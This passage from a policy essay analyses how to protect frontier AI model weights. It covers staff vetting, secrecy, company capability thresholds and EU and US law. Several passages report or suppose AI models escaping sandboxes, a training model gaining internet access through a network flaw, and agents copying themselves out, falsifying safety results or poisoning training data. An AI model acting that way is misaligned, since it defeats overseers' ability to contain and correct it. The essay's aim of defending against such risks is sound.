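An employer can ask an applicant about foreign contacts but can't check the answers against intelligence files. Lying on the government's clearance form is a crime, but an applicant who lied on a company form modeled on it would usually lose only the job.

Employment law also limits background checks. In California, a company that hires an outside investigator must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers and let them request a copy of the report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites Senate testimony that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate who was a foreign agent could read what investigators knew. The rule is meant to let honest people correct mistakes, and an exception for a few jobs with access to the weights would preserve that protection for nearly everyone else.

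*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways governments could help vet staff. The US government could give AI staff in sensitive jobs full security clearances, but only if they are American citizens. It could instead investigate selected people without granting a clearance, which might include foreigners but would need new legal authority. Or companies could submit names and receive a simple pass or fail.

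Chemical plants once had to screen staff against a terrorist watchlist in a similar way, and the programme identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with willing AI companies. Just Security notes that the memorandum lists help with vetting as one possibility. According to the SL5 Task Force's *PS-3 Personnel Screening*, the June edition of the SL5 standard treats such a partnership as the strongest option and the five levels as an alternative that a company can adopt by itself.

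Even government vetting has a problem with false alarms, because spies are rare. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, two of whom are spies, and the screening catches half the spies but wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. The screening would flag one spy and about 40 honest people. If the evidence is secret, those 40 may lose their jobs without being able to answer it. The anthrax investigation also produced a false alarm. The FBI spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, before turning to Ivins, and the government eventually paid Hatfill a settlement worth several million dollars.

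Mitch and colleagues add that government databases mostly cover terrorism, espionage and crime, so they may contain nothing about an engineer who is careless or suddenly in debt. A new clearance system would also compete for investigators with the existing one, which already has a substantial backlog.

### Screening by nationality

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to make Mythos 5 and Fable 5 available to any foreign person, including those in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for all of them. It also stopped its foreign employees from using the models, which they had helped to build. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

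An employee's country of origin is relevant to security because its government can threaten relatives who live there, or offer a reward that no company could match. But a rule based on nationality would exclude a large part of the field. Just Security cites an estimate that, in July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States had been born or educated abroad. That figure includes people who have since become American citizens, so a citizenship rule would exclude fewer than 70%. The loss would still be severe, and China, which recruits internationally, would probably gain from it.

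Such rules are also a crude way to find spies. A ban on foreign-born staff would have kept Fuchs out of Los Alamos, but it would also have excluded some of the Manhattan Project's best physicists, including Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, the refugee who led the division Fuchs worked in. It would not have excluded Hall, who also spied on the project, or Ivins, because both were born in America.

Excluding staff by nationality is unfair to people who have done nothing wrong. The Justice Department ran a "China Initiative" against economic espionage from 2018 to 2022, and ended it after several cases against academics collapsed and critics accused it of treating researchers of Chinese descent as suspects. An AI company that barred Chinese nationals would be deliberately treating people as suspects because of their origin. It might also create resentment among Chinese-American staff whom a foreign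 intelligence service was trying to recruit.

American rules on military technology contain a more precise test. In some circumstances they let a company give foreign employees access if it screens them for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel, business interests or continuing ties to officials. Just Security proposes adapting this for AI and making the checks stricter as the access becomes more dangerous. Most staff would need only a basic check, while those able to move weights or switch off safeguards would need the strictest. Such a check, repeated during employment, might have revealed Ding's ties to Chinese companies.

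Nationality would still determine access in a few cases. American policy is to refuse licences to share military technical data with Chinese nationals, and a company can't always predict when a model's answer will count as such data. According to Just Security, companies would probably have to exclude some employees from tests designed to produce weapons-related answers. That is a much narrower restriction than barring them from the models altogether.

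### What secrecy achieves

Research closure affects people outside the project, whereas vetting and compartments concern those inside it. The case for closure is that it slows the spread of dangerous knowledge. It may have slowed the German physicists, who never saw Fermi's measurement on graphite. The Soviet Union would have needed extra years to build its bomb without its spies, which gives some idea of how much delay complete secrecy about a weapon can cause.

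Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gives a different reason for secrecy. He distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expects more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, because more people can use and improve the technology. But he worries about openness close to the arrival of very advanced AI. If every discovery is public, the leading developer is only slightly ahead and may lose its lead if it adopts any safety measure that causes a delay.

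Suppose a developer is eight months ahead of its nearest rival and needs five months to make a new system safe. It can do the work and still be first. If open publication has cut its lead to two months, it has to choose between finishing that work and being first. A larger lead allows caution but doesn't guarantee it, since the developer could also use the eight months to extend its advantage or to gain power that nobody could check.

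It is less clear whether developers should reveal how advanced they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) analyses a simple mathematical model of competing teams and finds that the danger increases as they learn more about each other's capabilities. A team that can see how close the race is knows when skimping on safety could help it win. But in the early Manhattan Project, which was driven by fear of a German bomb, better information would have removed much of the reason to hurry. Germany had given up its attempt at a rapid, large-scale bomb programme by 1942, but the Allies did not establish this until late 1944. The model does not cover such a case because it assumes that all the teams are competing.

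Computer security researchers often publish software flaws so that companies can repair them, and many people expected the same practice to work for AI. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that this depends on whether defenders can use the information faster than attackers. A published method for getting weapons advice from a model may have no remedy as quick as a software update, particularly when other people already have copies of the model on their computers.

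### What secrecy costs

The graphite case also shows the main danger of secrecy. The German physicists had no published figure to reveal their mistake, and a closed AI project puts itself in the same position. If its staff misunderstand why a safeguard works, nobody outside can correct them.

Compartments can hide mistakes even from colleagues. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in his talk *Los Alamos from Below* that workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were storing material in dangerous quantities because secrecy rules had kept them from learning what it was. After a visiting scientist from Los Alamos noticed the danger, the army had to tell the staff more about the material before they could handle it safely. Similarly, a team retraining a model at an AI company might undo a protection it didn't know another compartment had added.

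Secrecy also limits safety research by outsiders. University researchers can't examine the inner workings of a closed frontier model, so they often study open-weight models, which may behave differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only ask a model questions will miss problems they could find by inspecting or retraining it.

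Outsiders also can do little to check what a company says about safety. An independent reviewer could read Anthropic's account of why Mythos 5 fell short of the company's higher weapons threshold, but could not repeat the exercises behind it. A company under commercial pressure may sincerely come to believe that an ambiguous result is reassuring, and secrecy keeps the people most likely to object from seeing the evidence.

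The last safeguard against this is staff who speak out, which strict security also makes harder. Someone in one compartment may see only part of a problem and wrongly assume that others have dealt with it. They can't show their evidence to a journalist or an outside expert without breaking their confidentiality agreement, and the monitoring that catches spies will also identify anyone who does. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*, that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns.

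A project can give staff a protected way to report dangerous conduct to people cleared to see the evidence. Those people need to be outside the company, because the complaint may be about its leaders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protection for whistleblowers as early as the second of their five levels. A project can't simply exempt anyone who claims to be acting in the public interest from its secrecy rules, since an employee who published the weights might make the same claim.

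### Sharing safety findings and closing capability findings

The usual compromise is for developers to publish what they learn about safety, keep methods for making models more capable to themselves, and let cleared outsiders examine the rest. Bostrom's analysis supports the first part, since he thinks openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good in both the short and the long term. Yudkowsky's 2017 conditions are stricter, because they make secrecy the default for discoveries in general.

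Sharing safety failures has already helped. If OpenAI had kept the Hugging Face attack secret, Anthropic might not have discovered its own models' break-ins and might have continued running the same faulty tests.

The division is harder to apply to research methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, makes a model both better behaved and more useful as a product. A paper that explains why a safeguard failed helps other developers repair theirs, but it also helps attackers decide what to try. Somebody has to judge such cases one by one, and a company that does so alone will be tempted to call a merely embarrassing result dangerous. It could instead report that a model has a certain ability, publish the test score, and withhold the training method. This would warn the public without showing competitors how to produce the ability, although they would learn that it is achievable.

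Outside access to unreleased models has begun on a modest scale. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, the American government's testing centre, examine models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments. The agreements are voluntary, so a company could withdraw when a review mattered most.

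Giving an outsider deep access also adds a possible insider threat. In the earlier example with 20 custodians, adding ten reviewers who could each take the weights alone would raise the chance of at least one willing thief from 18% to 26%. Reviewers don't need that ability. Many can question the model through a connection that doesn't give them the weights, and those who must inspect its inner workings can do so inside the weight enclave, using approved programs and under the same two-person rule as the staff.

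The reviewers also need to be independent of the company. If the company can choose them, end their access and veto what they write, their approval adds little to its own assurances. An agreement made before the review could let the company remove technical details that would help a weapon maker or a thief, but bar it from removing the reviewers' conclusion about whether the model is safe enough to use.

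## When strict security becomes obligatory: company thresholds and law

Strict security slows a company down, so developers don't apply it to every model. Instead, they promise to add protection when a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that they define in advance. This spares them from guarding harmless models heavily and lets outsiders see whether they keep that promise.

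Protection against theft has to be ready before release, because the dangerous ability may appear in the middle of training, weeks before anyone tests for it. The filters that prevent misuse aren't needed until release, when customers can first reach the model.

### Why late or noisy tests defeat a threshold

A company that waits for a dangerous test result before it starts work on security will be late by however long the work takes, which RAND estimates at six to twelve months for SL3. In a hypothetical example, scores on a weapons-related test rise by 3 points a month and 70 marks the dangerous level. A company that needs nine months to reach SL3 has to start when its best model scores 43. If scores can be wrong by 6 points either way, it should start at 37, two months earlier.

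The same method fails for SL5 because a two-year building programme would have to start 72 points below the dangerous level, before any model had scored a point. A company can therefore use thresholds to decide when to tighten access to its weights, but it has to commission shielded buildings and new chips based on a forecast.

Scores also don't rise steadily. A jump like the one in hacking ability in April 2026 can take a model past the starting point and the danger point at the same time. A test can also miss an ability if the testers don't know how to bring it out. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because outsiders may later find better ways of using it.

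Developers have two partial remedies. They can act when they can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done. They can also set a warning level below the threshold, as Google DeepMind does with "early warning" tests meant to show that a model may reach the threshold before the next round of testing. Both remedies cause false alarms, which add expense and delay. Missing a danger is worse, because a company can relax security it didn't need but can't recover stolen weights.

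### What the three leading developers promise

The table compares the thresholds most relevant to weapons of mass destruction. For Google DeepMind, it uses the September 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Developer and threshold | Protection it triggers | Attackers it is meant to stop | If the protection is not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1: significant help for people with basic training to make known weapons | The protections introduced as ASL-3 | Most non-state attackers and ordinary insiders | Since February 2026, no firm promise to pause |
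| OpenAI, High: meaningful help for novices to create known biological or chemical threats | "High" security controls during development; misuse safeguards before release | "External and internal adversaries", not further specified | No release until the safeguards are sufficient |
| OpenAI, Critical: helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the work without people | Not yet specified in the 2025 text | Not specified | "Halt further development" |
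| Google DeepMind, first CBRN level: enough help for actors with low to medium resources to add severe expected harm | Security roughly at RAND's SL2 | Professional opportunistic attackers | It may put release or development on hold |

Google DeepMind's recommendation of SL2 for CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) capabilities is the most surprising entry, because SL2 includes no defence against insiders and isn't meant to stop a crime syndicate. The company recommends SL4 only for a model that could automate AI research, the ability a rival state would most want to steal. Google's actual security may be much better than its framework requires, since it has defended itself against state hackers for years. But under the framework, Google could give a model that helps with biological weapons weaker security than RAND thinks necessary against criminals.

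OpenAI's controls for High models cover much of good industry practice, including job-based access limits, encryption, approval by several people for changes to critical systems, round-the-clock on-call staff and regular outside audits. But the framework doesn't tie them to a class of attacker, so an auditor could confirm that every control exists without learning whether the controls would stop a state attacker. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar complaint about the safeguards in general. It says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

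OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so an ability still counts towards the threshold even if any open-weight model of 2026 can match it. However, a separate clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change publicly, judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully and stay more protective than the other developer.

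OpenAI has no fixed security level for models that could help make nuclear or radiological weapons. It says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so it and the American government would decide on heightened safeguards together.

At all three companies, the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold work for the company that would bear the cost of stricter security. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a deputy decides, and may do so without the group's recommendation. The board can reverse the decision.

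### Anthropic's ASL-3 and the policy that replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, repeats a 2023 public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures keep the risk acceptable. Until 2026 Anthropic grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each stricter than the last. ASL-3 had one set of measures against misuse and another against theft.

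On 22 May 2025 Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 security and deployment standards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, though it hadn't established that it had. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had prepared the measures in advance, although its previous model did not require them. A threshold should work this way, with protections ready before a model requires them. The measures against theft included two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on outgoing data. Those limits were an early, looser version of the cap in the SL5 draft.

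The security standard covered attacks by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees, as well as broad, untargeted campaigns by states. It excluded attacks by states that specifically target Anthropic with new methods, and by roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Version 2.2, which took effect eight days before the activation, also excluded "sophisticated insiders", roughly staff who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights.

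Those are the employees best placed to steal a model, and RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop them, so ASL-3 was weaker than SL3 on this point despite the similar name. Anthropic published the exclusion, so outsiders could criticise it. But the company was able to narrow the requirement a week before it had to meet it, so the commitment was not very binding.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, a complete rewrite. The new policy relies on published Risk Reports and "Frontier Safety Roadmaps" of planned improvements, and it separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

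A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops and its rivals don't, the most capable models will come from less careful companies. RAND also judged that no company could reach SL5 alone, so a strict promise to meet that level could have stopped Anthropic indefinitely. But the new policy no longer promises a pause when competition is close, which is when developers are most tempted to neglect security.

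Anthropic later voluntarily postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory by January. InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that Anthropic moved pre-training from November to January to strengthen the model's alignment and the protection of its weights, and that it is moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work.

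Postponing pre-training protects a model better than postponing its release, because there are no weights to steal yet. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will itself judge whether the new protection is good enough.

### OpenAI and the Critical level

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. As with biology, the framework then requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified security good enough for such a model. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached this level.

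On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before. It promised isolated test environments, restricted network access, better encryption and stronger protection of the weights, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

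OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) explains the requirements. Programs written by a model must run in stronger sandboxes, and a breach at one point must not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. Software monitors all use of Astra with tools. If it flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors.

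Some Astra training and testing continued because it already met the requirements. Many other jobs stayed paused until staff could move them to the new environments. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning (training by rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and had put its largest planned run on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, partly because the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack. It released Astra two days later with restrictions on advanced hacking.

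It is debatable whether OpenAI kept its promise. Read strictly, the promise required the company to stop all development of Astra on 7 August, because it had no published standard for a Critical model. Read generously, the promise applied only once OpenAI had classified the model as Critical, and by 1 September it had specified new controls and stopped the work that did not meet them. The strict reading fits the rule's purpose better, since the framework says models *forecast* to reach the Critical level also need additional protection during development.

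On either reading, the protection came late, because OpenAI wrote the requirements after the ability had appeared and Astra's weights had already spent some time under weaker protection. To its credit, OpenAI then stopped expensive work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also began rewriting the framework.

OpenAI's September account lists two ways Astra could cause severe harm: malicious people could use it, or it could act without authorisation. The account doesn't list theft, although a thief would escape the monitoring and filters that guard against the other two. The company's measures of 7 August did cover the model's weights, but it did not say which attackers those measures should stop.

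A further incident led to stricter rules. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a flaw in the network's settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that frontier training should have no live internet access and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage.

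OpenAI disconnected training to contain its models, but this also blocks some of the routes a thief could use to steal the weights. The benefit is smaller once employees start using a model for daily work, because the model can then reach more of the internet and the company's systems.

The Astra case is the best available guide to what might happen if OpenAI's tests pointed to the Critical level in biology, where the same rule applies. The company would have less reason to release such a model quickly, because few legitimate customers would need one, whereas it could argue that defenders against hacking needed Astra. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that by November the company was giving a second Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers.

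### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

In its 2025 framework, Meta promises to stop developing a model that reaches its highest risk level, restrict access to a few experts, and protect against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The second condition greatly weakens the promise, because a company could meet it by deciding that good security was too expensive. In its August 2025 framework, xAI sets a clearer goal of protecting its most important model information from a motivated non-state actor. This goal is close to SL3 but does not cover attacks by states.

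The leading Chinese developers have made more general commitments. In May 2024, Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the international commitments made at the Seoul AI summit, which include safeguards to protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic pledge that covers the security of their infrastructure. Neither document specifies how much security a model needs at a given level of capability.

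A developer that publishes its weights needs a different kind of threshold, because security protects its model only until release. The important promise would be to withhold the weights of a model that gives serious help with a weapon. A short delay like Z.ai's for GLM-5.3 is no substitute, because safety work before release does little to limit what people do with the weights afterwards.

Independent graders rate all these frameworks poorly. In July 2025 SaferAI gave Anthropic 35% and OpenAI 33% for risk management, with Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI all below 25%. In December the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for safety and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, three of them Chinese, got a D or worse.

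These grades cover overall safety practices and rest mainly on what companies publish, so a company with good but secret security would get little credit for it. They also predate the events of 2026. Both graders ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest, but neither thought they were doing well. Later that winter, one of the two withdrew its promise to pause.

### What the law requires

Three laws now turn some of these promises into duties.

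The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, explains the security requirement. Signatories set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors".

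A draft of the Code from March 2025 required at least RAND's SL3. The final version replaced that minimum with a goal that each company sets for itself, though it also lists measures such as encrypting stored weights and checking staff who handle them. The Code exempts a model from the security commitment if somebody has already published the weights of a more capable one. This exemption reflects premise 5 of the argument for strict security, since a thief gains little from a model inferior to one that anyone can download. But a model can be weaker overall and still better at biology, so a regulator should apply the exemption to each dangerous ability separately.

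OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. No Chinese developer was among the original signatories. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that their protection is adequate.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly about transparency. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by people inside or outside the company. The law sets no minimum standard for those practices, so a company could comply while promising little. Because a company could face a penalty for falling short of what it promised, its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague promises. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons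 for the change within 30 days.

SB 53 requires companies to report serious incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, the company would not have to report the theft, even though a warning would be most useful before anyone was hurt.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required protection against unauthorised access "including by sophisticated actors", the closest any American state would have come to mentioning spies. Later amendments brought the law close to California's, but with faster incident reporting and a new state office to oversee developers.

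| Rule | Who is covered | What it requires on security | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | Adequate protection of the model and its infrastructure | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Publishing security practices for unreleased weights and following them | The state's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
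| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Much the same as California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies that signed | Internal controls in general | Auditors that the companies hire | None |

Only the European penalty is large enough to affect a frontier developer's budget. It could reach €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. A fine of $1 million would be less than the yearly cost of a small security team.

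In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate legal compliance document that covers California's requirements and serves as the company's public summary under the European Code. OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. A regulator who can enforce only the legal document may therefore be unable to enforce the company's strictest promises, such as halting development at the Critical level.

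### The accord and the bills before Congress

The United States has no federal law on the security of frontier models. The White House accord is voluntary, and its signatories include Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the government has since set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. Auditors could check how well developers protect their models from theft, but they would first need a standard for that protection.

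Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal bills have largely stalled, though that may change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. Hashim and colleagues describe three serious proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, which they consider the strongest, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, long enough for several new generations of models.

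Testing before internal use would suit a security threshold much better than testing before release. But a new model's weights already exist before evaluators can test it, so a regulator would also need the power to inspect security before training begins.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with employee-like access, speed limits on AI improving itself, and pacing the frontier. Under the last principle, InfoCom reports, the government could block the training or use of a model whose abilities had passed certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards and security. Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, made a similar proposal the same day. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want companies to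 prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross an agreed threshold, but do not say who would enforce this.

### Should the law set the level?

None of these laws explicitly requires protection against states. The European rules come closest, because a regulator could argue that foreign intelligence services are "expected threat actors" for any company with a leading model. Companies don't clearly promise this protection in their own weapons thresholds either, and security at the two leading companies was reportedly at or just below SL3 in December 2026. This leaves a gap for models at the CB-1 level, since a state could steal one and then lose control of its copy.

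The United States briefly had a broader rule. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued export controls that would have required licences to send the weights of the most capable closed models to many countries, with security conditions for the data centres that held them. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. Its stated objections were mostly that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with allies.

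The first argument for letting companies set their own security level is their expertise. A company's engineers know where copies of the weights are and which controls would break the training software, while a regulator might write a checklist that was out of date when it took effect. A law requiring SL5 today would effectively ban frontier models, because nobody can yet meet that level. Compliance costs might also drive out smaller developers and leave two or three large companies in control of the most dangerous models.

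The main argument for a mandate is that most victims of a weapon would be neither the company's customers nor its shareholders. In the earlier invented example, better security cut the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 1% and prevented 900 expected deaths. If a government values preventing a death at $10 million, the benefit is $9 billion a year. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion in lost business, the same security saves the company an average of $90 million a year. At a price of $500 million a year, the company would lose money by paying for the security, although the public benefit is 18 times the cost.

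This result depends heavily on uplift. If the stolen model adds 0.02 percentage points to a group's chance of success instead of 2, the public benefit falls to $90 million, and the security isn't worth $500 million to anybody. People who think models give little help with weapons can therefore consistently oppose a mandate.

Competition strengthens the case for a common minimum standard. Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause partly because rivals might not pause too. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other developers had comparable standards. A common minimum would reduce that disadvantage only among the companies it covered, and developers abroad could still spend less on security.

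Most of the practical objections apply to a law that prescribes security measures. A law could instead name the attackers that a company must be able to stop, let the company choose its measures, and have independent specialists try to break in. For a model that gives serious help with biological or chemical weapons, SL3 would be a reasonable minimum now, since RAND thinks a company can reach it within a year. The company should have to meet SL3 before it trains any model that it expects to give such help.

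A regulator cannot fairly fine a company for failing to protect its systems against states, because doing so may be impossible. A government could instead set a date for SL4 and fund a programme like Nevo's to make SL5 possible. It would still need the power to stop the training of any model too dangerous to guard at SL3.

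## How security bears on other catastrophic risks

The power to stop the training of models that nobody can secure would also affect risks other than weapons. It would slow developers who are racing one another, and it could determine who controls the most capable systems. Many people who worry about racing or about who controls these systems also want strict security, though others think it could make some of these dangers worse.

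### Racing

Developers in a race have less time to find and fix faults in a new system. Theft leaves them even less time by bringing more developers to the frontier, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The team expects that, on the present course, companies will build very advanced systems before they can protect them from theft by states, foreign governments will steal those systems, and an intense race will follow.

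A rival that steals only a model's weights may fall behind again when the developer releases its next model, but one that also steals the training methods could erase the developer's lead permanently. Protecting those methods should therefore matter more to someone who worries mainly about an AI race than to someone who worries mainly about terrorism.

Strong security gives a developer more time for caution, but it also increases the reward for hurrying. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* quotes Amodei's remark that, because AI can help make smarter AI, a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". If automated research triples the speed of progress, a developer that stops for eight months of safety work gives up two years of progress at the old pace. Hurrying would gain the developer much less if rivals could steal the results.

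Fear of losing can have the same effect as the hope of winning. Hendrycks and colleagues think officials in a race might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of an AI system rather than fall behind. They contrast this with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project. When colleagues feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, he set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million.

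Secrecy can increase this fear because each government has to guess how far the other has progressed. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 set off a panic about a "Sputnik moment", although later analysis suggested that the model's performance could have been predicted from existing trends. *Safety Features* proposes that a government project keep the analysts who track foreign progress apart from the staff who build the AI, because the builders would have a reason to exaggerate that progress.

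Security can protect the time needed for safety work, but something else, such as a law or an agreement with rivals, has to make the developer use that time for safety.

### Loss of control

People lose control of an AI system when it pursues goals they did not intend and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. A thief might run a stolen system with fewer precautions than its developer would, as Yudkowsky feared, and every extra operator is another chance for people to lose control.

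Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a 10% chance of losing control of its system, and that each of three thieves would have a 20% chance. The chance that at least one of the four loses control is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8³, or 54%. Perfect security would prevent the thefts and reduce this to 10%. If the system were much harder to control, with a 50% chance for the developer and 60% for each thief, perfect security would reduce the total from 97% to 50%. Security can never bring the total below the developer's own risk. The calculation overstates the danger from theft because it treats the four failures as independent, when copies of one system share the same faults.

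Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that a stolen system able to do AI research could go on improving after the theft. An ordinary stolen model loses much of its value within months, as open-weight models catch up, but this one might not. The thieves could also use it to build stronger systems without hiring skilled researchers. The group includes researchers from Chinese universities and Western safety organisations, and its recommendations came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants.

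Clymer and colleagues want developers to be able to stop well-resourced hackers and insiders before AI agents can improve rapidly to catastrophic capabilities, meaning the ability to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They count improvement as rapid if it happens within about a year, with little computing power and help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills.

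Their definition of "little computing" is puzzling because it covers anything below 100 times what frontier developers use for training, an amount hardly any thief could gather. If they meant a hundredth of what developers use, many more thieves could gather it. They are highly uncertain whether AI will ever improve itself this fast, so this part of the argument is more a reason to prepare early than a forecast.

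The thief might also be the AI system itself. Clymer and colleagues describe agents that copy their own software onto the internet, acquire resources and become extremely dangerous only after months or years of self-improvement. Several defences against human thieves would hinder this too. A limit on outgoing data works the same way whoever sends the data, and a machine that runs only signed programs will block unsigned code written by a model. The Hugging Face break-in is a reason to take this possibility seriously, since OpenAI had expected its sandbox to contain the models.

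These security measures do not make the AI system itself safe. An agent that does a company's research needs access to code, data and computers, so it can do harm without escaping the company's computers. Clymer and colleagues describe agents that falsify the results of safety experiments, plant dangerous goals in the training data for later models, or divert computing from approved experiments to research of their own. Guards and shielded rooms do not prevent this. Developers can counter it by understanding in detail how they train and test their systems, and by monitoring their own computers for unauthorised work.

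### Pauses and treaties

If nobody knows how to make a system safe, one response is to stop building it. MIRI's team favours a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI that might last for decades. It wants governments to prepare for one by building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere.

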